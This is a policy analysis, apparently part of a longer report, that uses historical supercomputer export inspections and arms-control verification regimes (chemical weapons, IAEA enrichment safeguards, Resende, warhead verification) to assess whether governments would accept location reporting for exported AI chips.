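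India still wanted American machines after it built the Param. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported in *Export Controls* (1998) that the Param line ran on US microprocessors and that American officials had been unable to get access to test its speed. By 1996, India's main nuclear research center was planning to buy a Cray, even though the United States had earlier blocked such sales and the center had built its own supercomputer. The head of the center's computer division told Martin and Raghuram that it needed the Cray for high-speed jobs.

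India could therefore turn down one machine and later buy a better one on easier terms. An AI company in Jakarta or Johor could do the same only if other chips met its needs in the meantime.

### Who got lighter terms

Hong Kong had the strictest arrangement that has been publicly described in detail. Tech Monitor reported that the Hong Kong Observatory had to keep its Cray behind a glazed wall under 24-hour camera surveillance, to prevent China from using it for anything but weather. Only a handful of officers with security clearance could go in. Chan Chik-cheung, a senior forecaster, was not among them and called the arrangement "all political". The observatory accepted these terms to get a machine it had long awaited.

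Less is public about mainland China. In November 1993, the Clinton administration agreed to let China buy an $8 million supercomputer that it had blocked in a dispute over missile sales to Pakistan. *US lifts ban on sale of computer* (Whitaker, 1993) described the approval as a gesture to improve the atmosphere before a summit and mentioned no safeguards. The article is evidence that diplomacy could lead the US to approve a sale, but it does not show what China let Americans inspect.

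Close allies faced conditions too. When a member of the British parliament asked for the terms Washington wanted to attach to a supercomputer for London University, a trade minister declined to publish them (Hansard, *London University Computer*). As with the Gulf deals, the people whose work the terms affected were not told what they were.

Israel got a US supercomputer for a classified site without letting any Americans in. A US review group had voted against the sale because, as a Cray official put it, the computer was "going into a black hole". According to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*, the sale went ahead after Washington changed its export policy. Computers of that speed no longer counted as supercomputers, so they no longer needed a security plan.

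GAO reported that Britain, Germany and France did not let American officials check computers on their soil, but did the checks themselves and sent Washington the results. This is a working precedent for a host-run verifier for AI chips, but only among allies, and Washington did not extend the same trust to China.

### Powers that Commerce did not use

A security plan could give the exporter a great deal of access. The Commerce Department's bureau had the final recipient sign the plan, and its guidance shows that the safeguards depended mainly on the destination and the computer's speed (BIS still published a sample plan in the 2000s). According to GAO, the conditions on a license could include:

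- limits on who could use the machine
- inspection of its logs and output
- visits at short notice, in which officials or company staff would review its programs
- remote electronic monitoring

Commerce officials told GAO in 1998 that they no longer reviewed logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They regarded monitoring as ultimately the exporting company's job.

Buyers that signed plans allowing remote monitoring of their supercomputers may have guessed that nobody would use it, which weakens their consent as evidence that buyers will accept machines that report to an exporter. With NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, similar monitoring would begin the day an operator enrolled.

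The idea of a machine that reports on itself is also decades old. By 1994, American developers were working on sealed recorders modeled on aircraft black boxes, and on "meltdown" software that would stop a computer if the manufacturer did not update it on time. Two years later, researchers at RAND, a policy institute, studied electronic tags that could combine satellite positioning, encryption and wireless links to report where exported equipment was. They warned that buyers would turn to untagged goods unless every seller used the tags.

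### China's conditions for a visit

In the 1990s, the US government relied on occasional visits to check on exported supercomputers. Congress made the visits compulsory for many computers after reports that Russia and China had got around the controls, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997). In one case, 17 computers had gone illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The law, which President Clinton signed in November 1997, required the Commerce Department to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) that American companies sold to about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia.

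China had refused such checks since the early 1980s on grounds of sovereignty, but in June 1998 it agreed to allow them with heavy restrictions. Critics in Congress said that under the deal China treated American requests as non-binding and chose whether and when a visit would happen. A Chinese ministry would do the checking, and US embassy staff could attend only by invitation. No check could take place more than six months after the computer arrived. Iain Baird, a Commerce official, gave a milder account, saying the US commercial attaché was present while the ministry did the checking.

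The agreement also excluded computers that had arrived before it took effect and most computers sold without a license. Commerce therefore had a legal duty to make visits that China had not agreed to. *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* reports that Commerce had completed checks on 104 of the 390 computers exported in fiscal year 1998. Nearly two-thirds of the other 286, or roughly 190, were in China. All 104 completed checks were favorable, but an unfinished check had found that two computers might have gone to a military user.

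Cooperation then improved. The Commerce Department announced its hundredth check in China while Norman Mineta was commerce secretary, between July 2000 and January 2001. Most of the checks were on high-performance computers. The total works out at around 40 a year, up from none, though Mineta had a diplomatic reason to praise it.

American officials still wanted visits to be routine. Kenneth Juster, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, argued that his staff could base licenses on a Chinese buyer's good standing only if they could check it regularly, according to FreightWaves' *U.S. wants more assurance of export compliance from China*. He was also offering an incentive, since easier checks could make licenses easier to get.

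In April 2004, as USINFO (2004) announced, Commerce and China's Ministry of Commerce agreed on new procedures for inspection visits, which the Chinese ministry arranges and its officials join. By October, Juster was saying that visits had become more routine after years of frustration (USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004)). China had moved from refusing inspections to arranging them, but it kept the principle it had defended since the 1980s, because no American could inspect a Chinese company without a Chinese official's help.

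Visits could be regular without being thorough. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) found that Commerce had approved 26,340 licenses in three years, 28% of them for countries of concern, and had followed up few of those with a check. Two years later, the Commerce inspector general's *U.S. Dual-Use Export Controls for China Need to Be Strengthened* criticized officials for using checks on goods that a buyer in Hong Kong could have sent on to China without a license.

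### Sixty days to say yes

Under the 2004 understanding, China could avoid an inspection without formally refusing it by leaving the request pending. By 2022, BIS had a backlog of Chinese companies it could not verify. It put 33 of them on its Unverified List in February and another 31 on October 7. Listing is a moderate penalty. A listed company can still buy American goods, but its suppliers cannot use license exceptions and must do more paperwork.

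On the same day in October, BIS set a timetable for the penalty. If a host government prevents a check for 60 days after BIS asks for it, BIS starts putting the company on the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, BIS starts moving the company to the Entity List, which generally means that suppliers need a license they are unlikely to get.

In mid-December, about ten weeks after the policy began, BIS removed 25 Chinese companies from the Unverified List because officials had completed satisfactory checks with the Chinese ministry's help. It removed another 27 in August 2023, a few days before the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, visited China. Diplomacy probably influenced the second date. But Chinese officials could have arranged these visits before the policy began, so the speed of the first round suggests that the deadline mattered.

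The same policy failed with Russia. In December 2022, BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because their government was still preventing checks. Russia already faced broad export controls over its invasion of Ukraine, so its companies had little American trade left to protect. The penalty works only on a buyer that still expects to be supplied, as Malaysia does today. That might change if Chinese chips became good enough.

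BIS also expanded its checks elsewhere. It reported more than 1,500 checks worldwide in 2023, then a record, covering all kinds of controlled goods. In the late 1990s, US embassies took three years to check 20 computers.

### What made a visit tolerable

Four features seem to have helped governments accept visits, and three of them made the visits less useful to the exporter. Host officials in the room could see everything the American inspector saw and stop a question that went too far, but they could also warn the company. Advance notice let a site put away confidential material, but it would also have let a smuggler borrow a computer to replace a missing one. India's objection to surprise inspections and China's control over dates suggest that governments valued notice highly.

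Inspections were also easier to accept because they covered so little. A visit normally confirmed that the computer was where it should be. GAO reported that visits could not establish how the owner used the machine, partly because the visiting officials had no training in computers. Finding out would have meant searching the computer's internal records, which GAO called costly and intrusive. Governments that admitted inspectors therefore agreed to disclose much less than telemetry would reveal.

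The fourth feature, a penalty for refusal, instead gave the host a reason to agree without reducing the information the exporter received. But China's turnaround in 2022 came after the penalty was added to a procedure it had accepted 18 years earlier. There is no sign that a deadline alone would have persuaded China in the 1980s, or persuaded India to let Americans run its weather computer.

### Where a reporting chip differs

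A government that accepts inspection visits may still reject a chip's location reports. The reports provide the same narrow information as a traditional check, but they remove most of the control that made visits acceptable.

A host state gives permission for each inspection visit, and can delay one to show displeasure. Automated reports need permission only once, after which 100,000 chips reporting daily would send the exporter 36.5 million reports a year. Stopping those reports would be an open breach, whereas the state can pass off a postponed visit as a scheduling problem. Diplomats may value that ambiguity more than engineers would expect.

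No host official is present when a chip responds to a query, either. A government could regain some of that official's role by receiving a copy of each report, or by running the verifier itself, as Britain, Germany and France ran their own computer checks. Advance notice is harder to restore, because a smuggler could prepare if chips were queried only at set times.

An inspection shows where a computer is on one day, but a year of daily reports also shows when a site grew, when it lost chips and how quickly it replaced them. The exporter could limit what it learns by deleting reports once they pass its checks, or by ending the reporting requirement as chips age. Some supercomputer controls also ended as machines aged. The American security arrangements at India's weather center ended after about five years, and the machine for Israel did not need a security plan once faster computers had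 become common. NVIDIA has not announced an end date for Fleet Intelligence.

Constant checking may make trust harder to earn. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), a joint paper by American and Russian specialists, argued that if one side has complete control over a computer, the other gets no chance to show good faith. It called for small steps through which Russian institutions could prove themselves reliable. One co-author worked at Arzamas-16, the nuclear weapons laboratory that later received the 17 illegal computers, and an exporter could fairly take that as a reason to keep checking. A host could still ask for fewer reports after each year in which its chips stayed where they belonged, which would give it a reason to comply besides the next shipment.

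## Whether limiting what inspectors see has won consent in arms control

Governments tolerated American visits to their supercomputers partly because the visitors saw so little. Arms-control negotiators have similarly used written rules and special equipment to limit what inspectors see, because inspectors have to enter chemical plants, uranium enrichment halls and weapons sites that hold many secrets unrelated to cheating. Some of these arrangements have lasted for decades, while others worked in trials and then went unused. Comparing them helps show whether governments agreed because inspectors would see less, or because they wanted the agreement anyway.

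### What a host may cover

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, bans making, storing and using chemical weapons. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), routinely visits plants that members declare. A member that suspects another of violating the treaty can also request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The host may not refuse, but under a rule called managed access it may shield secrets as long as it still shows that it complies.

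Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the host's options include:

- removing sensitive papers from offices
- covering displays, stores and equipment, including computers
- logging off computers and turning off data displays
- limiting the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present
- having inspectors choose a set number of buildings or rooms at random instead of entering all of them
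- in exceptional cases, admitting only individual inspectors to certain areas

In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation. If inspectors suspect a hangar where an air force keeps a secret aircraft, the host could cover the aircraft and lift one corner of the sheet to show a wing rather than chemical shells. Inspectors could also wipe the floor for traces and learn from the analysis whether a banned chemical was there, but nothing about the aircraft's coatings.

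Shielding makes cheating easier. If one room in 20 holds banned shells and inspectors may choose five, they have a 25% chance of finding them. The host also has time to prepare, because it gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands and may then take up to 108 hours to let the team into the site. Inspectors partly offset this delay by watching the exits and checking vehicles that leave, though they may not search people or private cars.

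### The trials that shaped the rules

The United States proposed very intrusive inspections in 1984, when few people expected the Soviet Union to agree. After the Soviet Union accepted mandatory challenge inspections in 1987, American officials had to consider what Soviet visitors might see at secret American sites, and by 1991 the United States was asking for limits on inspections.

Britain did much to develop those limits. From the late 1980s, British officials practiced challenge inspections at their own military sites, with some playing inspectors and others hosts. They told negotiators in Geneva that a host could protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment and negotiating access room by room. Other governments held trial inspections at civilian chemical plants, including one in West Virginia in 1989.

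Chemical companies feared that inspectors enforcing the Chemical Weapons Convention would learn their recipes and production figures. In 1993, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical matters, concluded that the treaty involved an unavoidable trade-off between checking compliance and protecting trade secrets, but that companies could reduce the risk by preparing in advance. The main American industry association helped work out the inspection procedures and then lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty.

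Managed access made inspections bearable by protecting trade secrets, but American chemical companies already had other strong reasons to want the treaty. It restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined, and the association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. The companies had also spent years trying to distance themselves from chemical weapons.

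The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives host states no such right. A Malaysian official asked to accept American monitoring could fairly cite that law.

### An inspection nobody has requested

No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The inspectorate trains for one every year, but many members have not made the arrangements an inspection would need. As of May 2025, 107 members had not told the inspectorate which radio frequencies inspectors could use, and 51 had not named a point of entry.

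Members with suspicions have used milder procedures. OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that France and others jointly asked for clarification of another member's conduct in March 2026. According to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), a Russian state media report, some members have also sought clarification about allegations that Sudan's army stockpiled chlorine weapons, and the OPCW has offered Sudan technical help to investigate. Sudan has a seat on the council examining the allegations, but Matiashe's *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that members chose other African countries for the term beginning in May 2027.

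Hosts have agreed to challenge inspections, and to remote monitoring in some supercomputer security plans, but neither has ever been used. Governments may avoid requesting challenge inspections because an accuser could expose its intelligence sources, invite retaliation or be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. Managed access increases the last risk by limiting what inspectors can see. Routine inspections, which the OPCW has carried out at thousands of industrial sites, are therefore better evidence of consent.

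### Two hours' notice at an enrichment plant

At uranium enrichment plants, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) most need to see the hall that holds the centrifuges, but companies want to keep the centrifuges' design secret. The centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise its share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Reactor fuel usually contains less than 5% uranium-235, and a bomb needs around 90%. An operator could switch from making fuel to making bomb material by changing how pipes connect the centrifuges, so inspectors want to see the pipes.

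For more than a decade, disputes over access to sensitive areas delayed a standard approach to inspecting gas centrifuge enrichment plants, according to Walker's *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (2017). In November 1980, the United States, Japan, Australia, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands began negotiating with the IAEA and Euratom, Europe's nuclear inspectorate. They settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access". Menzel, who led the American delegation, presented this in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (1984) as the answer to a long search for credible inspections that protected sensitive information.

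The 1983 arrangement requires an operator to admit inspectors to the centrifuge halls within two hours of a request. That is enough time to cover a sensitive part but probably not to rebuild the piping. The negotiators expected four to twelve of these visits a year at plants up to a certain size.

Hosts also worried about one another. Walker found that by late 1981 the British and West Germans feared the Dutch would make their own deal for the centrifuge plant at Almelo. The three countries shared centrifuge technology, so any disclosure at Almelo could have exposed all of them. Cloud computing creates a similar problem when a Malaysian operator agrees to reports that expose an Indonesian bank.

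The arrangement lasted, but Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006) pointed out in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* that it had no specific measures for catching an operator that secretly fed in extra uranium to make undeclared reactor fuel. Inspectors were visiting some plants 17 to 21 times a year without being able to detect this. The negotiators had not addressed that kind of cheating, so more access to the centrifuges would not necessarily have made it detectable.

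Boyer and colleagues proposed extending a method that inspectors already used at some fuel factories. Each day, the operator logs the plant's contents on a tamper-resistant computer called the "mailbox". Inspectors arrive at random times, open the mailbox and compare its records with what they find. The formula for the chance of catching a violation is the same as for sampling chip records, with days on which cheating is visible in place of false records.

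In one example, a plant would have to cheat on 19 of 351 possible days to make a significant amount of undeclared fuel. Inspectors would need 13 visits a year to have at least an even chance of catching it. The operator does not report live and cannot know in advance which day's record the inspectors will check.

### Brazil's hidden centrifuges

In April 2004, Brazilian officials stopped IAEA inspectors from seeing many of the centrifuge components at a new enrichment plant in Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites* reports that the officials acknowledged hiding parts of the plant to protect industrial secrets. Brazil said its centrifuges used a novel design. Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* explains that the design reportedly relied on two magnetic bearings instead of one, and that Brazil feared two hours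 would be too short to shield it.

Both sides then compromised. In October, Brazil let inspectors see the pipes and valves but kept other components behind panels. The head of its nuclear commission said the IAEA was no longer asking for "total and unrestricted access", according to Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection*. In November, Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, announced an agreement in principle that he said would allow credible inspections and protect commercial secrets (Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005)).

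According to Squassoni and Fite, the apparent terms let Brazil hide the bearings in the plant's first section but required it to redesign the casings for later sections. The terms also gave the IAEA extra surveillance where uranium gas enters and leaves the machines. Brazil inaugurated the plant in May 2006, according to Morrison's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*.

Brazil's Resende plant is the best evidence that protecting a host's secrets can win its consent to inspection. Between April and November, the terms of access changed and Brazil agreed, while the plant, the government and the reward for agreeing (permission to start enriching uranium) stayed the same. The test is imperfect because pressure on Brazil also grew as the dispute became public.

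The panels also left unresolved some observers' suspicion that Brazil was hiding a German or Pakistani centrifuge design it had acquired covertly. The IAEA could accept the panels because its inspectors needed to track the uranium and didn't need to know where the technology came from.

### A protocol Brazil would not sign

The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997, gives inspectors more information and access to more places, so they can look for secret nuclear work as well as check declared material. States can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that could help someone build a bomb. Britain's version, published by the UK government (2018), also commits the agency to keeping the frequency and intensity of its activities to the minimum needed to meet the protocol's aim.

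More than 140 countries have brought into force an Additional Protocol to their nuclear inspection agreements, but Brazil had not signed one in 2025. In 2004, a Brazilian diplomat said the extra measures were unnecessary for an open democracy that kept its commitments. Better panels for hiding equipment from inspectors do not address the wider grievance that Squassoni and Fite describe, which is that the nuclear powers were asking more of countries that had already accepted inspection while keeping their own advantages.

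The United States gave itself more protection under the IAEA's Additional Protocol than most countries have. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) describes a "national security exclusion", which lets the United States decline to apply the protocol where doing so would give the IAEA access to activities of direct national security significance. Brazilian officials suggested they would want a similar exclusion if Brazil ever signed the protocol.

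Brazil did accept reciprocal inspections of nuclear sites with Argentina, which a joint agency has run since the early 1990s. In 2011, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that a regional arrangement of this kind could substitute for the Additional Protocol when members considered selling enrichment technology. That removed one of Brazil's practical reasons to sign the protocol.

### Instruments that both sides have to trust

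Letting a country cover the objects being inspected has sometimes been enough to win its consent. Under New START, a treaty that took effect in 2011, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on the other country's missiles. The host could cover each warhead as long as the inspectors could still count them.

Checking what is inside a warhead requires secret measurements. In a joint paper to the NPT Review Conference (2010), Britain and Norway wrote that the host has a duty to prevent disclosure and that inspectors have a duty to avoid gaining information that could help spread nuclear weapons. Inspectors therefore have their own legal reason to want to see less, which an exporter checking AI chips does not have.

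An information barrier is equipment that measures something secret and shows the inspector only a yes or no. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on one from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative, a project for putting plutonium from dismantled weapons under international inspection. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* describes how the equipment would count neutrons and measure gamma rays to check whether plutonium was present, which isotopes it contained and how much of it there was, without showing inspectors the detailed readings.

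In *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, Shea (2001), who ran the IAEA's office for the project, also considered material that its owner had processed until none of its properties could reveal weapon secrets. Inspectors could examine this material more freely, but it would be harder to show that it came from a weapon.

With an information barrier, the host must be sure that the measuring machine leaks no secret data, and the inspector must be sure that its result is correct. A machine supplied by the inspector might contain a hidden recorder, while one supplied by the host might indicate a pass whatever is inside the container. After a measurement, the host won't let the machine leave because it may retain secret data, but the inspector can't trust a machine that has been left overnight with the host.

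Engineers have several partial remedies. The two sides can design the machine together from simple parts, test it on material that is not secret and seal it between uses. They can also choose copies at random. For example, the host could supply ten copies, and the inspector could pick one for the measurement and take the other nine home. The measurement would count only after the inspector had dismantled those nine. If the host has rigged one copy, there is a 10% chance that the inspector will use it. If the host has rigged two or more, at least one will be among the nine, and a thorough examination will find it.

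Britain and Norway tried designing an inspection together. According to the UK government, the two teams used a preparatory visit in December 2008 to negotiate what inspectors would see, and in June 2009 they held a mock inspection of the dismantling of an imaginary warhead. Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain the non-nuclear inspector, so each experienced the other's difficulties. The two countries also jointly built an information barrier.

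Good equipment doesn't guarantee confidence in an inspection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes an American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011 in which participants' confidence in the process was easy to disrupt, even though the two governments were close allies.

### A measurement that contains no secret

In 2014, the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method that would avoid recording the secret at all. It compares a warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine:

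1. The host knows how many neutrons will pass through the reference warhead to each detector. It secretly loads each detector with the number needed to bring the total to an agreed figure, such as 5,000. If 1,200 neutrons will arrive, it preloads 3,800.
2. The inspector decides at random which set of loaded detectors to use with the reference warhead and which to use with the one under test.
3. The two sides fire neutrons through both objects and read the detectors. If the objects match, every detector shows about 5,000, just as it would if nothing stood in the way and no one had preloaded it.

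A fake that let through 1,700 neutrons instead of 1,200 would produce a reading of 5,500, which is 500 too high. Random variation is only about 71 counts either way, so the inspector would notice. The host could load one set of detectors to hide the fake, but there is only a 50% chance that the inspector would use that set on the fake. The host's chance of succeeding five times in a row is about 3%.

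In 2016, Glaser, Goldston and two colleagues demonstrated the method with arrangements of steel and aluminum cubes. They could detect an arrangement that differed from the reference without revealing the shape of one that matched. The experiment showed that the physics works, but it didn't test whether a state would consent to the inspection. Inspectors would also need a genuine warhead as the reference, perhaps one they had picked at random from a deployed missile.

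### The biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975 but has no inspectorate. Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have created one. Their draft let hosts manage inspectors' access and included rules for protecting commercial secrets. On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it, and the talks collapsed. He argued that the draft would put national security and confidential business information at risk without improving anyone's ability to verify compliance.

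Shielding more from inspectors would have eased the worry about secrets but strengthened the complaint that inspectors would learn nothing useful. The United States also objected to the draft's possible effects on export controls.

In biological inspections, it is hard to separate evidence of cheating from legitimate secrets. Chemical inspectors can test a sample for a list of banned compounds and ignore everything else. But a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same tanks and organisms, and a single swab might pick up a drug company's valuable strain. American drug companies were also wary of the protocol, and they had no exports at stake comparable to the chemical industry's $600 million.

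### Comparing the cases

The ratings in this table are judgments, and "reward" means what the host stood to gain by agreeing.

| Case | Reciprocal? | Neutral inspectorate? | Host's control over equipment | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons treaty | Yes | Yes | May cover equipment and limit sample analysis | Trade, and rivals disarm too | Routine inspections work; no challenge inspection requested |
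| Enrichment plants, 1983 | Mostly | Yes | May cover sensitive parts | Freedom to run commercial plants | In use for decades |
| Resende | Weak | Yes | Panels hide the centrifuges | Permission to start the plant | Settled in seven months |
| Additional Protocol | Partly | Yes | May negotiate access | Varies by country | Most countries joined; Brazil did not |
| New START | Yes | No | May cover warheads | Limits and information on a rival's weapons | Inspections ran from 2011 to 2020 |
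| Trilateral Initiative | Yes | Yes | Shared | Faded as relations changed | Prototype shown in 2009, never used |
| UK-Norway exercises | Roles reversed | No | Shared | Knowledge only | Worked as an exercise |
| Zero-knowledge method | Not tested | Not tested | Host loads detectors; inspector assigns them | None | Worked on metal cubes |
| Biological protocol | Yes | Planned | May shield secrets | Weak for the United States | Rejected |
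| American monitoring of AI chips | No | No | Operator installs software that NVIDIA designs | Access to chips | Some monitoring accepted; chip reports mostly untested |

Hosts could protect secrets in every arms-control case, so protection alone cannot explain why only some agreements succeeded. Reciprocity and a neutral inspectorate do not fully explain the difference either, because the biological protocol offered both and failed. Reward fits the results best, but it is easy to conclude afterward that a government that signed must have had something to gain. The exercises and the laboratory test also provide little evidence about consent, since no government had to decide whether to be bound.

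Some governments withdrew consent without any change in what inspectors could see. Iran began applying the Additional Protocol in 2003, stopped in 2006, resumed in 2016 under a deal that lifted sanctions, and stopped again in 2021 after the United States left the deal. New START inspections paused during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during its war in Ukraine, although the covers used to hide warheads from inspectors worked as well as before.

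The evidence therefore suggests that privacy plays a limited role in winning consent. At Resende and in the 1983 negotiations, the hosts wanted to run enrichment plants and had a specific secret to protect, so limiting inspectors' access helped produce agreement. Limiting access further did not help when a government objected to the deal itself or lost interest in it.

### How far this applies to AI chips

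American monitoring of AI chips is neither reciprocal nor run by a neutral inspectorate. Reciprocity could affect how intrusive the monitoring is, as well as whether other states accept it. Washington sought tighter limits on chemical inspections once it realized that Soviet inspectors might visit American sites. It has no similar reason to limit chip reporting, because host states such as Malaysia will not collect reports from American data centers.

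The host also has less control. An air force can cover an aircraft an hour before inspectors reach it, but a data center operator cannot hide part of a chip's firmware in the same way. The operator could inspect the data leaving the building and block everything except an agreed report. A government could also adopt the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that a host which withholds one kind of evidence must offer another. For example, a Malaysian ministry might keep its chips from answering pings but let a neutral inspector check serial numbers in randomly chosen racks.

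Resende is a promising model for location checks because a chip's identity and rough position are separate from its workload. An operator can hide the workload, as Brazil hid its bearings, while the exporter still learns which chip it is and roughly where it is. Checks on who is renting the chips and for what purpose are closer to the biological case. The customer's name or the nature of the work may be both confidential and the evidence the exporter needs, so a design that hides it could also make the check useless.

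Chip negotiators could also copy the mailbox arrangement. In Johor, each chip could send a signed daily report to a sealed computer that Malaysian officials guard. Inspectors could open it on random dates and compare the reports with the racks. Smuggling is easier to catch this way than secret enrichment because a stolen chip usually stays missing. If a chip were absent for half the year, inspectors making two random checks would have a 75% chance of noticing. BIS would receive no live feed, though Malaysia would still have to accept the checks.

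A neutral inspectorate might make those checks easier to accept. The OPCW cannot send a citizen of the accusing country on a challenge inspection, whereas NVIDIA is an American company enforcing American rules. But a neutral body still needs money from powerful members. In November 2026, the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its share. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the OPCW might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria.
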